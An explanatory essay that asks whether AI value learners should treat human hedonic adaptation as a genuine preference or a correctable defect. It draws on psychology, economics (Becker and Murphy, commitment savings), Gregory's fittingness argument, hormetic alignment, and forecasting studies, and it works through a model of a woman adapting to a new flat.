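# Should Value Learners Treat Human Hedonic Adaptation as a Preference or a Defect?

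## What hedonic adaptation is and what a value learner has to decide

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of good or bad feelings about a circumstance that hasn't changed. People feel strongly about a pay rise or a bigger house at first, and less strongly later. This psychological phenomenon has become a practical problem for people who build value learners, which are AI systems that infer what a person values from choices, ratings or statements, and then act on the inference.

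Suppose a woman with such an assistant moves out of a dark one-room flat into a lighter one with a balcony. For about a month she is delighted. By the third month she rates her days about the same as she did before the move, although nothing about the flat has changed, and she has started looking at listings again. The assistant has her ratings, her searches and perhaps a few remarks to learn from.

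Suppose a woman's delight in her new flat has mostly faded. A value learner might infer that the flat mattered to her only for the good feeling it gave, so it is now worth little to her and a fresh improvement would be worth a lot. It might instead conclude that the flat is as good for her as on the day she got the keys, and that she has stopped registering how good it is. It could then help her notice the balcony again, or at least save her the expense of moving every year. Or it might leave the matter to her and ask whether she minds that the delight wore off. Some people would mind a great deal, while others would find it odd to spend a third month marvelling at a balcony.

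### Other things that fade

Frederick and Loewenstein (*Hedonic Adaptation*, 1999) count anything that weakens the long-run emotional effect of a circumstance, good or bad, as adaptation. Lyubomirsky's (2011) example, a new mansion in the hills, is almost the same as the flat. But other things in the flat lose their effect for other reasons, and a value learner that treats all these cases alike will make mistakes.

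In the first week, she looks up whenever the tram under her window rings its bell, but by the fourth week she has stopped. This is habituation, in which a response to a stimulus weakens because the stimulus is repeated. The standard definition, quoted in the review *Habituation to pain*, excludes weakening caused by tired muscles or dulled sense organs. Researchers can check for these causes by changing the stimulus. In an experiment from *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, rats worked to switch on a light at the front of their chamber, and their effort declined over half an hour. When the experimenters moved the light to the back, the rats worked harder than they had at the start, so fatigue could not explain the decline.

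Satiation is a temporary loss of appetite for something a person has just consumed. If a woman eats dumplings until she can't face another, her appetite will return after a day's break. *Subjective functions* (2025), a paper on learning agents, treats this effect as hedonic adaptation, citing a 1981 finding that a food becomes less pleasant as people keep eating it. The two are better kept separate here, because adaptation seems harder to reverse. A weekend away might make the woman enjoy her flat a little more, but probably not as much as she did in her first month there.

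When aspirations rise, her standard changes rather than her feelings. She may enjoy the balcony as much as ever but now think a proper flat has two bedrooms. To detect this, the assistant would ask her what counts as good enough and check whether her answer has changed. In practice, feelings and standards often change together, and her answer to a question like "how satisfied are you with your home?" reflects both. That answer can also change through rescaling, where she means something different by a rating of 7 but feels the same.

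An adaptive preference, by contrast, is a desire that has shrunk to fit what is available, often under deprivation. For example, a tenant might stop wanting a balcony after years of being refused one.

Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* that even hedonic adaptation in the strict sense is a family of processes. They collect eight explanations from the literature, including the senses' responsiveness to change, comparison with other people, shifting aspirations and norms of modesty. They think psychologists have modelled adaptation too closely on the way eyes adjust to light. This criticism is fair, and it is relevant to any assistant that hopes to "fix" adaptation as though it had one cause.

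### Tolerance, liking and wanting

Tolerance is the need for a larger dose to get the same effect, often with discomfort when the dose stops. *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (Solomon and Corbit, 1974) explains it with two processes. The primary process starts as soon as the drug arrives and stops as soon as it is gone. It triggers an opponent process, which produces the contrary feeling and builds and fades slowly. At any moment, the person's feeling is the primary process minus the opponent process. An early dose therefore brings a peak of pleasure before the opponent process builds up, then a lower plateau. When the drug wears off, only the opponent process remains, and the user feels craving.

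Opponent-process theory explains tolerance by also assuming that use strengthens the opponent process and disuse weakens it, while the primary process hardly changes. After weeks of regular doses, the opponent process starts sooner, grows larger and lasts longer. The same dose now makes the user feel roughly normal, and the craving afterwards is far worse.

Some of the evidence came from dogs given ten-second electric shocks. During the first few shocks, a dog's heart sped up, in some animals by 150 beats a minute. When the shock stopped, the rate often fell 20 or 30 beats below its resting level and took up to a minute to recover. After several sessions, the shock barely raised the rate, but the dip afterwards was deeper, sometimes more than 50 beats, and lasted two to five minutes. Solomon and Corbit saw the same pattern in parachute jumping, love and opiate use.

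In *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, Solomon (1980) described how a new opiate user goes from rest to euphoria to craving and back to rest. An experienced user starts from craving, reaches contentment, and then falls into "abstinence-agony". Solomon used "habituation" and "tolerance" as synonyms, but the difference matters because a person can stop noticing a tram without suffering when the line closes.

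Losing the flat would hurt too, so pain on withdrawal does not by itself distinguish tolerance from hedonic adaptation. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, explain that the underlying theories differ over the neutral point. In the theories behind the treadmill, the level that feels neutral moves, whereas in Solomon and Corbit's theory it stays fixed and a counterforce pulls the feeling back towards it. In everyday life, someone with a tolerance needs more of the same thing just to feel normal, while the woman in the flat already feels normal. Tolerance can also depend on expectation. Frederick and Loewenstein describe experiments in which rats learned to survive heroin doses that would once have killed them when the drug was given at the usual time and place, but the same dose was often fatal somewhere new.

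Drugs also show that wanting, the drive to seek an experience, can diverge from liking, the pleasure it gives. The two normally rise and fall together, but in addiction, according to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, wanting stays extremely strong long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) attributes this to the brain's mesolimbic dopamine systems, which on their theory drive wanting but not liking. In vulnerable people, drugs make those systems more reactive for a long time, so wanting grows and liking does not. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* adds that the circuits for liking are small and fragile while those for wanting are robust, which may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

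A search or a purchase is therefore primarily evidence of wanting. The woman's evening browsing of the listings is evidence that she wants another flat, but not that she would like it for longer than she liked her current one.

### The treadmill and the set point

The term "hedonic treadmill" comes from a 1971 essay by the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell, "Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society". They built on the work of Harry Helson, who began with colour vision (Edwards, 2018, *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*). Helson's central idea was the adaptation level, the level of a stimulus that produces no response in either direction, which is a kind of average of what the person has met before. Someone who has mostly lifted light things will find a medium-weight box heavy, but after a week of lifting heavy boxes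 will find the same box light.

Brickman and Campbell applied this to money, prestige and pleasure in general. A good thing pleases while it is above the adaptation level, but it also raises that level, so the pleasure fades and only a further good thing will restore it. They added comparisons with other parts of one's life and with other people, so a salary may disappoint because a colleague earns more. One of their bleak conclusions was that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood".

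Writers often use "treadmill" and "set point" interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. The treadmill is the claim that feelings drift back after a change. The set point is the long-run level of happiness to which a person is said to return. That term dates from a 1996 paper on twins by David Lykken and Auke Tellegen, who thought the level was largely genetic. A person could accept that feelings drift back without accepting the genetic explanation. In the original treadmill, everyone returns to neutral, while *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006) argues that set points lie away from neutral and differ from person to person. How far people return at all is an empirical question.

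### What a value learner infers

A reward function gives every outcome a number, higher for better. Engineers can write one by hand, but hand-written reward functions tend to miss much of what people care about, so researchers try to have machines learn them. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, named the general task the value learning problem, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places several families of methods under it. The most relevant here is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function.

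That search needs an assumption about how sensible people are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) points out that the method assumes the person is close to optimal, which is false when she is still learning what to do. The assumption also fails when she has biases, which are systematic ways her choices or judgements depart from her preferences, the things she values. An observer sees only the combined effect of her preferences and biases. The researcher Owain Evans, interviewed in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), gave the example of someone who has promised to clean the house but goes to a party instead. That could be a lapse, or she could value living for the moment. Evans thought telling the two apart is difficult, and perhaps impossible in general.

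Adaptation raises the same problem about a feeling instead of a choice, which makes the problem somewhat worse. Even if the assistant could measure the woman's happiness perfectly every month, it would not know whether the decline reflects what the flat is worth to her or a weakness in how she registers worth.

The question doesn't arise for many assistants because of how they are designed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that personalised assistants treat the preferences they currently infer as a fixed target. Such an assistant would rate the flat highly in month one and poorly in month three, without evaluating the change.

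Another source of evidence is the person's second-order preferences, meaning preferences about her own preferences or feelings, such as a wish to enjoy the flat for longer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) calls these meta-preferences. In its proposal, a system can estimate but not observe a person's true well-being, and her meta-preferences limit how far the system may shift what she wants while trying to improve her life.

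### A model of the flat

Some arithmetic makes the disagreement exact. Let *v* be how good the woman's circumstances are. Let *b* be her baseline, the level of circumstances she has come to treat as normal. Her felt happiness, *h*, is how good the moment feels, and it is the gap between the two:

*h* = *v* − *b*

Each period the baseline *b* moves toward *v* by α(*v* − *b*), where α, the adaptation rate, lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 she never gets used to a change, and at α = 1 she is fully used to it by the next period.

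Frederick and Loewenstein use the same updating rule in different notation and apply it to a salesman's week, with a rate of 0.5. He is used to selling three encyclopedias a day. On Tuesday he sells five and feels +2. On Wednesday he sells twelve and feels +8. On Thursday he sells four and feels −4. On Friday he sells five, the same as on Tuesday, but feels −1 instead of +2.

The example of the flat also uses α = 0.5 and one period per month. Both *v* and *b* start at zero, and the move permanently raises *v* by 4. In the first month she feels 4. The baseline then rises to 2, so she feels 2 in the second month, then 1, then 0.5, and so on. The happiness she feels from the move never adds up to more than 8, however long she stays.

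Suppose instead that her circumstances improve by 1 every month. She feels 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and gets ever closer to 2, where the monthly improvement and the monthly adaptation balance. She is on a treadmill, because her circumstances must keep improving just to keep her feeling near 2. When they stop improving, the feeling falls back toward 0.

A general rule lies behind both results. In each period the baseline rises by α*h*, so *h* equals that period's rise divided by α. Add up any stretch of periods and the intermediate baselines cancel, which leaves

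total *h* = (final *b* − starting *b*) / α

For the flat, that is 4 divided by 0.5, or 8. The rule has odd consequences. If she has the flat for one month and then goes back to the old one, she feels 4, then −2, −1, −0.5 and so on, which adds up to zero. Brickman and Campbell's remark about unhappy childhoods also follows from the rule, because a low starting baseline leaves more room to rise.

The model is a simplification made for this discussion, and its total of zero for a month on a sunny balcony shows its limits. Frederick and Loewenstein note that some experiences are pleasant without any favourable comparison (an average pizza still tastes good), and they add a constant to account for this. A personal set point would be another constant. They also list cases that a simple average of the past can't capture. Russian émigrés who lost fortunes in 1917 apparently went on comparing their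 lives with their old wealth for decades. Prisoners often find the last days of a sentence the hardest, seemingly because they have begun adapting to a freedom they don't yet have.

The model also covers only a moving baseline, under which a further improvement feels as large as it ever did. Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish this from desensitisation, in which feelings dull in general. In their example, a prisoner whose baseline has moved is calmer in his seven-foot cell and cares more than before about getting a nine-foot one, while a desensitised prisoner is indifferent to both cells.

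The model is still good enough to show how the readings of the flat differ when applied to two ten-month plans, both with α = 0.5. In the first, the woman moves at once and gains 4 points. In the second, her circumstances improve by half a point a month, through small repairs and the occasional better room.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 10 | Ten-month total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
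| Move at once, *v* | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Move at once, *h* | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 8.0 |
| Slow climb, *v* | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 27.5 |
| Slow climb, *h* | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 9.0 |

If *h* is what matters, the fading is part of what she values. The assistant should then recommend the slow climb, which scores 9 against 8, even though she spends most of the ten months in worse circumstances. On this reading, a good level that has become normal adds no further value, although losing it would subtract as much as gaining it once added.

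If *v* is what matters, the assistant should tell her to move at once, since that option scores 40 against 27.5, and should treat the fall in her ratings as a fault. It would also have a reason to correct the fault. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the long-run felt happiness from the move from 8 units to 40, but it would also stretch out her losses by the same factor.

If the person decides between *h* and *v*, or how much weight to put on each, the assistant must also learn her choice from her. It cannot learn this from her monthly ratings, because they measure *h* at best, and she would give the same ratings whether she wanted *h* or *v*.

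## The view that adaptation is part of what people value

Anyone who thinks the fading is part of what the woman values needs reasons other than her ratings. There are decent arguments from everyday taste, economics, the philosophy of emotion and AI alignment, but they do not all support the same conclusion.

Suppose she cares only about her felt happiness, *h*. Her fading delight is then a real loss of value, and the assistant should count it as one. She would also want to adapt more slowly, at least if she expected more gains than losses. So she only tolerates adaptation. Adaptation would be part of what she values only if she would turn down the slower rate even when she could have it without giving up anything else.

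### Getting tired of a song

Someone who has played a song forty times in a week is tired of it and wants a different song. If her assistant made the forty-first play as thrilling as the first, it would not be giving her what she wanted. She might then play the song all year and enjoy every minute, but probably few people would choose such a year.

MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, summarises a 2009 essay in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky treated boredom as a subtle part of human values. People want to get bored with replaying one level of a video game, even if the pixels change shade, but not with breathing or thinking. A contributor to *Against Against Boredom* objects that removing boredom would serve people's feelings and not their well-being. It would also be unnecessary, since a world can be full of interesting things while its inhabitants can still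 be bored. On this account, people want variety for its own sake and not as a way to get more *h*. A person who couldn't be bored would get plenty of *h* from one song but would miss out on the varied life she wants.

But tiring of a song is mostly satiation, and the song is good again after a month without it. Golf seems to be similar. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, 2025) cites a finding that another round is worth less to someone who has played recently, and that its value recovers after a while. The woman's enjoyment of her flat doesn't recover like that, and she has no second flat to alternate with. A varied life also doesn't strictly require anything to fade. She could love forty songs equally, for ever, and play them in turn because she likes her days to differ.

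A defender of the view can reply that this would be hard work. If every old delight kept its full strength, she would have to force herself to leave the balcony each time she wanted to see a friend. That is fair, but it shows only that the fading is useful to her, perhaps as an aid to learning and exploring, and not that she values it in itself. The variety argument does establish that people want their pleasure in some things to fade. Most people want this for songs but would be sorry if it happened to their marriages. An assistant would have to learn such preferences one item at a time, because a taste for new songs is poor evidence of whether someone wants their pleasure in a flat to fade.

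### Past consumption inside the utility function

Economists have had a formal place for adaptation since at least the early 1970s. A utility function is the economists' counterpart of a reward function, and in its simplest form only today's consumption counts. In models of habit formation, past consumption counts too. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, write the function as

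*u*(*t*) = *u*[*y*(*t*), *c*(*t*), *S*(*t*)]

Here *c* is consumption of the good that may be habit-forming, *y* is consumption of everything else, and *S* is a stock that past consumption of *c* has built up. The stock grows with each new unit consumed and wears off at a rate δ. The person can also spend money to shrink it faster:

change in *S* = *c* − δ*S* − (reduction bought by spending)

In the model of the flat, *h* = *v* − *b* is already a special case of a habit-formation utility function. Let *c* be her circumstances, leave out the spending, and let utility be *c* − δ*S*. Then δ*S* moves toward *c* at the rate δ, just as the baseline *b* moves toward *v* at the rate α.

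Suppose instead that utility is the square root of *v* − *b*, so that each extra unit of improvement adds less than the one before. With a baseline of 0, circumstances of 4 give her 2 units of utility, and one more unit of improvement would add 0.24. Once her baseline has risen to 3, the same circumstances give her only 1 unit of utility, but one more unit of improvement would add 0.41, so she has more to gain from it. Becker and Murphy call the drop in satisfaction from a given level of consumption "tolerance", and the tendency of consumption now to raise consumption later "reinforcement".

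The extra 0.41 doesn't guarantee reinforcement. A rational person also considers the future satisfaction and earnings she will lose by consuming today, and adds that loss to the market price. Becker and Murphy call her potentially addicted only if the pull to consume outweighs this rising full price, so that consuming more now leads her to consume more later. They apply the idea to heroin and cigarettes, but also to music, religion, work and people's standard of living.

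In this account, a woman who foresees that she'll get used to the flat and takes it anyway isn't making a mistake, because her decision already allows for the pleasure fading. If her assistant deleted *S* from her utility function to "correct" her, it would no longer be maximising her utility. Becker and Murphy also have some evidence that people look ahead even with addictive goods. They cite an estimate that eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, the new health information had cut cigarette consumption per head by 34%.

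But addicts also pay to bind themselves, which the theory has trouble explaining. A person following a consistent plan has no reason to make one of her own future options worse. A penalty for smoking in March would hurt her if smoking then were best for her, all things considered, and would be unnecessary if it weren't, because she wouldn't smoke anyway. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested whether smokers want such penalties. A bank in the Philippines approached smokers in the street and offered some of them, at random, a savings account into which they could deposit money for six months but not withdraw it. Those who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity.

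Of the smokers who received the offer, 11% signed up. On average they staked 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income. In a surprise test after twelve months, smokers whom the bank had offered the account were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. As Giné and colleagues point out, standard models such as Becker and Murphy's predict no demand for a product like this. The spending term in the equation for *S* doesn't account for the demand, because it represents paying to shrink the stock, for example through a course of treatment, while a deposit leaves the stock unchanged and makes relapse expensive.

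A defender gets little support from the fact that 89% of the smokers declined, or that 66% of those who signed up failed to quit. The bank had approached smokers in general rather than people trying to quit, and the take-up was comparable to that of nicotine patches and gum.

A better reply is that the deposits are evidence of a conflict over time, because a smoker in January distrusts what she will do in March. An economist can then keep *S* in the utility function and give up only the assumption that people stick to their plans. But the function then describes how past smoking affects the pleasure of today's cigarette and the choice to light it, and a smoker can fit that description perfectly while wishing she didn't. The economic models therefore give an assistant good reason to take the fading into account, but much less reason to think the person wants to keep it.

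### Whether fading happiness is fitting

Gregory (2026), a philosopher at the University of Southampton, defends adaptation differently in *Take in Your Hen*, starting with Julia Donaldson's children's story *A Squash and a Squeeze*. In the story, an old woman thinks her house is too small, and a wise old man tells her to take in her hen, then her goat, her pig and her cow. When she turns them all out, the house seems enormous and she is delighted. Gregory thinks she could have been right both times, even though the house hadn't changed.

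He begins by treating happiness as an emotion like fear or anger, which can suit its object or fail to. Philosophers call this fittingness. Fear that your cancer has spread is fitting, but fear of a house spider is not. Fittingness is separate from usefulness. Laughing at your boss's unfunny joke may be prudent, but amusement would still be unfitting. The obvious rule for overall happiness is to be happy to the extent that your circumstances are good.

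The problem with that rule is that goodness has no upper limit but happiness does. Even a perfect life could be longer and a perfect world could hold more people, whereas a finite mind can only feel so much. If happiness had to stay strictly in proportion to goodness, it would never be fitting to be happy at all, since any finite amount of good is less than 1% of an unlimited scale. Gregory finds this unbelievable. If someone loses their home and family, faces violence, and then overnight regains everything, including their safety, surely they should be happier than they were the day before.

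Suppose instead that happiness rises with goodness and levels off near some fixed amount of goodness. Gregory imagines that the realistic possibilities for a person today lie between 5 and 10 units. If happiness levels off at 1,000 units, a paradise, then even the luckiest such person should be only slightly happy. If it levels off at 2, roughly the life of a fourteenth-century labourer, the same person should be almost maximally happy whatever happens to their love life or their football team. A level in between might suit them, but people in much better circumstances would always be elated, and people in much worse circumstances would always be indifferent. So the mapping from goodness to happiness has to change with a person's circumstances, which means some adaptation is fitting.

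His example is clean drinking water, which he supposes is worth 4 units. For someone who has never had it, its arrival calls for being 80% happy. Later, when clean water is commonplace, the same good calls for only 55%. One equation that reproduces both figures is

happiness = 100 × (1 − *e*^(−*kg*))

where *g* is goodness and *k* falls from 0.4 to 0.2 as people get used to the water.

| Goodness of circumstances | 4 | 8 | 12 |
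|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting happiness when the water is new (*k* = 0.4) | 80% | 96% | 99% |
| Fitting happiness when it is commonplace (*k* = 0.2) | 55% | 80% | 91% |

An improvement from 8 to 12 adds about 3 percentage points on the original curve, which is already near its maximum, and about 11 on the later curve. People lose some of their joy in the water but regain the ability to respond when something else improves.

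The argument shows that a medieval labourer and a modern office worker need different curves, but it doesn't obviously show that one woman needs a new curve three months after moving into her flat, since a single curve with enough headroom might serve her for life. Gregory answers this when he discusses how fast people should adapt. If a marriage went on meriting the joy of the wedding day, he argues, the couple would stay near their ceiling and could hardly respond to later good news. One flat probably wouldn't take the woman to her ceiling, but a flat, a marriage and a good job together might, if she felt each of them at full strength for ever. Gregory adds that adaptation shouldn't be instant, because happiness has to last a while to count as a response at all.

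Gregory doesn't claim that adaptation is good for people or that people want to adapt. He mentions an estimate that 60% of any gain in income brings no lasting happiness, and notes that adaptation also spares people in bad circumstances from continual misery, but he sets both points aside as irrelevant to whether adaptation is fitting. He also doesn't claim that every case or every speed of adaptation is fitting, and he allows that the old woman's might not be.

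He also leaves open what the curve should track, which matters a good deal for the woman in the flat. If only new goods merit happiness, her delight should fade as the move recedes. If happiness should instead reflect how much better things are than they might easily have been, a short lease could keep her delight fitting for years. And if it should reflect how far things exceed what was recently probable, a move she had been expecting for months merits little joy even on the first day. (All three tie happiness to a person's prospects, so they can also make contentment with very little fitting, which is the worry about adaptive preferences.)

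A value learner needs to know what she prefers, and Gregory's argument doesn't settle that. She could agree that her calm in month three is entirely fitting and still wish she were delighted. The argument may even count against reading her ratings as a measure of worth. Clean water is worth 4 units throughout the example, and only the happiness it merits changes, because happiness has a ceiling. Preferences have no such limit, so she can prefer the new flat to the old one, a house with a garden to both, and so on. An assistant persuaded by Gregory would treat *h* as a measure whose scale keeps shifting, and would use *v* to find out how good her life is.

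Gregory takes no position on whether strict proportion is still an ideal, one that creatures are excused from meeting because there is a ceiling on how much they can feel. If it is, adaptation is second best, and a person who became able to feel more would need less of it.

A wish to have fitting feelings could connect "fitting" to "preferred". Many people seem to have this wish, and would not want to feel cheerful at a friend's funeral. If the woman has the same wish about her home, restoring her first-day delight would give her a feeling she considers misplaced. But that wish would be a second-order preference, and the assistant would have to find out whether she has it.

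### Values that shrink with repetition

AI designers have their own reason to want value to fall with repetition. In the paperclip maximiser thought experiment, an AI values each new paperclip no less than the last, so it turns the whole world into paperclips. As a remedy, Henry proposes "hormetic alignment", named after hormesis, a pattern in which small doses of something help and large doses harm. For example, Henry cites an analysis in which people who drank up to 600 millilitres of coffee a day had a lower risk of depression, while those who drank more had a higher risk.

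The proposal treats each repetition of a behaviour as a dose that sets off the two processes from Solomon and Corbit's theory, a brief pleasant one and a slower unpleasant one. In Henry's default settings, the chemical trace behind the pleasant process clears at 2% a minute and the trace behind the unpleasant process at 0.4%, so the unpleasant trace lasts about five times as long. The unpleasant process also has a higher maximum strength, but it stays weak until its trace has built up. Well-spaced doses therefore do more good than harm, but if doses come too close together, the unpleasant processes add up and the total effect turns negative.

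As the rate of repetition increases, total utility rises to a peak and then falls below zero. The agent aims for the peak and must not cross the zero point, called the hormetic limit. Henry gives the example of an office of ten people who need roughly one paperclip an hour. The peak is at 0.015 paperclips a minute and the limit at about 0.025. If the office instead needs a single batch of five, the peak is at five paperclips and the limit at about twelve. For other behaviours, the agent would estimate the settings from similar ones in a database, and ask a human if it found none.

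Henry adjusted one of the model's settings until the peak matched the target number of paperclips for an office, so a human still has to judge how much is enough. The approach also assumes that a person's pleasure or displeasure can stand in for the value of a behaviour. Henry acknowledges that some of its assumptions about emotion still need validation, and lists the use of pleasure as a proxy for human values among the unsolved ethical problems. Some combinations of settings produce no limit, so the paperclip maximiser problem returns.

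The sixth paperclip is worth little because the office already has enough, regardless of how anyone feels. A clerk could be thrilled by every new paperclip and still have a use for only five. But assistants also repeat things for which no amount is obviously enough, such as compliments, reminders and jokes. For these, a person's weakening response may be the best available sign that the assistant should stop. A value learner that gave the hundredth compliment the same value as the first would be tiresome and wrong about what its user values.

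But Henry's agent treats the unpleasant process as a harm and spaces out its behaviour to reduce it. In the model, weakening the unpleasant process raises both the peak and the limit, so a person who adapted less could enjoy more. Hormetic alignment, like the economists' function, takes adaptation into account but gives no reason to preserve it.

### Tolerance to a drug

A heavy smoker has built up a tolerance to nicotine and feels dreadful without it. If adaptation is part of what people value, her tolerance and dependence presumably are too. An assistant that applied this view without exceptions would keep ordering her more and more cigarettes.

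The taste for variety doesn't explain the smoker's case, since she wants the same thing again. Her misery between cigarettes also doesn't seem a fitting response to her life, when nothing in it has got worse except that she isn't smoking. Henry's agent would try to hold her below the limit. Becker and Murphy come closest to defending her habit. They accept that many addicts are unhappy, but say that people often turn to addictive goods because of events such as a divorce or a death, and that addicts would be "even more unhappy" if someone prevented them from consuming. That may well be true of the smoker this afternoon, but it is harder to believe that stopping would still leave her unhappier next year, given that other smokers staked a fifth of a month's income on quitting.

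Suppose her assistant offered her a free and harmless pill that removed her tolerance, so that two cigarettes had the same effect on her as twenty do now. Very few smokers would refuse. Likewise, in Becker and Murphy's own model, a rational user of a harmful good will spend money to shrink the stock of past consumption, and will spend more as the stock grows. So she would pay to reduce her tolerance even though the model treats it as part of her preferences.

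A defender of the view could concede the tolerance example and still defend the song, and perhaps the flat, as adaptation that people value. But the assistant would then need some way to tell which kinds of adaptation a person wants to keep, and the monthly ratings don't contain that information.

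## The view that adaptation is a defect an assistant may remove

If a smoker would gladly take a pill that removed her tolerance, the woman in the flat might take one that kept her delight from fading. The case for letting an assistant offer it goes roughly like this:

1. People pursue good things partly for how those things will make them feel.
2. Adaptation takes much of that feeling away.
3. People don't foresee that it will.
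4. Natural selection shaped adaptation because it helped their ancestors reproduce, not because it made anyone's life go well.
5. So an assistant that corrects adaptation serves the people it works for.

The opening premise is hard to deny. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, point out that people marry, divorce and choose careers based on guesses about how they will feel and for how long. But the word "partly" matters, because people also value things that may have little to do with mood, such as meaning, achievement and identity, as Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) mention in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. The woman may have wanted the flat so that she could draw by daylight or put her father up for a week, and those reasons are as good in month three as they were in month one.

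Adaptation also takes away bad feelings. A defender of the argument therefore needs an assistant that can slow adaptation to gains without affecting adaptation to losses, and it isn't obvious that this is possible.

### What people fail to foresee

Gilbert and colleagues ran six studies with more than a thousand people. In one study, people who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after a break-up, and the researchers compared their predictions with reports from people whose relationships had ended. Other studies dealt with failing to get tenure, losing an election and being turned down for a job. Across the six studies, people expected to feel bad for longer than they did.

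The paper's title refers to the explanation that people rationalise their setbacks ("he was never right for me anyway") without noticing, so they leave this out of their forecasts. This can't explain why the woman expected too much from a balcony, since people don't rationalise good news in the same way. Gilbert and colleagues list five other causes, which can affect forecasts of good events too. She might picture the flat only on a sunny day, or hold a false theory about what makes people happy. She might expect too much because she enjoys the forecast itself. She might start from her first-day joy and correct too little for time, or forget everything else that will fill her days.

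*Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) describes some direct evidence about gains, from a study in which people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later with and without one. Those who got a kidney later reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who didn't reported a higher one. The study followed the same people over time, which makes it more convincing than a comparison between different people.

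Riis and colleagues matched 49 people with kidney failure, who spent about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week, with 49 healthy people of similar age, education, race and sex. Everyone carried a palmtop computer for a week. It beeped at random moments, usually once in every 90 minutes of the day, and they rated their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

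| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood over the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate of a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estimate of mood on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimate of mood if never ill | 1.16 | – |

The measured gap between the groups was 0.13, too small to distinguish from chance in this study. Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about 1.05 points. The patients thought their illness was lowering their mood by 0.55 points, although they had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients were imagining the joy of getting well and mistaking it for the everyday experience of being well.

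The study is limited because nobody measured the patients before they fell ill and only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, although those who declined rated their typical mood about the same (0.74). The researchers doubt that patients mean something milder by "very pleasant", but they can't rule it out.

How accurately people forecast their feelings depends on what they are forecasting. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, studied 643 students receiving exam grades and 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. People were better at predicting how strongly they would feel about the result than how often they would have those feelings or how much the result would affect their general mood. Lench and colleagues also think the wording of earlier studies exaggerated the error. When researchers ask people to imagine being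 refused tenure and then ask how happy they will be "in general" a year later, people tend to answer how they will feel when they think about tenure.

Gilbert and his collaborator Timothy Wilson had already rejected an earlier version of this criticism. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), they argued that the review behind it omitted contrary studies and miscoded others. The review team's reply, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, argued that the pattern remained after the recoding Gilbert and Wilson wanted. Both sides accept that people can overestimate how long a feeling will last, which is the error that matters for the flat.

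If Lench and colleagues are right, the woman may have known how the balcony would feel when she stood on it and thought about it, but misjudged how often she would think about it. In that case, a reminder might help her more than a pill. The comparison with a home is loose, though, because grades and elections are single events.

### A faulty forecast and a blameless feeling

Loewenstein and colleagues turn this kind of error into a formula. Let *u*(*c*, *s*) be the utility of consuming *c* when one's tastes are in state *s*. A person now in state *s*′ who tries to predict that utility arrives at

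*ũ*(*c*, *s* | *s*′) = (1 − β) *u*(*c*, *s*) + β *u*(*c*, *s*′)

Her forecast mixes how she will really feel with how she would feel if her tastes stayed as they are today. The weight on today's tastes, β, which Loewenstein and colleagues write as α, is the strength of the bias. At 0 she forecasts perfectly, and at 1 she assumes her tastes will never change. In between, she sees which way her tastes will move but underestimates how far.

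The snack experiment they cite shows the pattern. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, or just after lunch. Among those due to get it late in the afternoon, 78% of workers who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. Among those due to get it after lunch, the figures were 42% and 26%. Treating these percentages as utilities, which is a very rough approximation, would put β between 0.3 and 0.4.

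Take β = 0.4 for the woman in the flat. The state of her tastes is her baseline. By month three she will feel 1, but with her baseline from before the move she would feel 4. Her forecast is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4, or 2.2. The same sum over ten months gives her forecasts for the two plans she was choosing between:

| | Felt happiness she expects | Felt happiness she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Move at once | 20.8 | 8.0 |
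| Slow climb | 16.4 | 9.0 |

She moves at once, which is the worse plan by the standard of felt happiness. Loewenstein and colleagues derive similar results for whole lifetimes. In their model, people who get used to what they consume spend too much early on, then spend more than they planned as their standards rise. Higher standards also make income worth more to them, so they may put off retirement.

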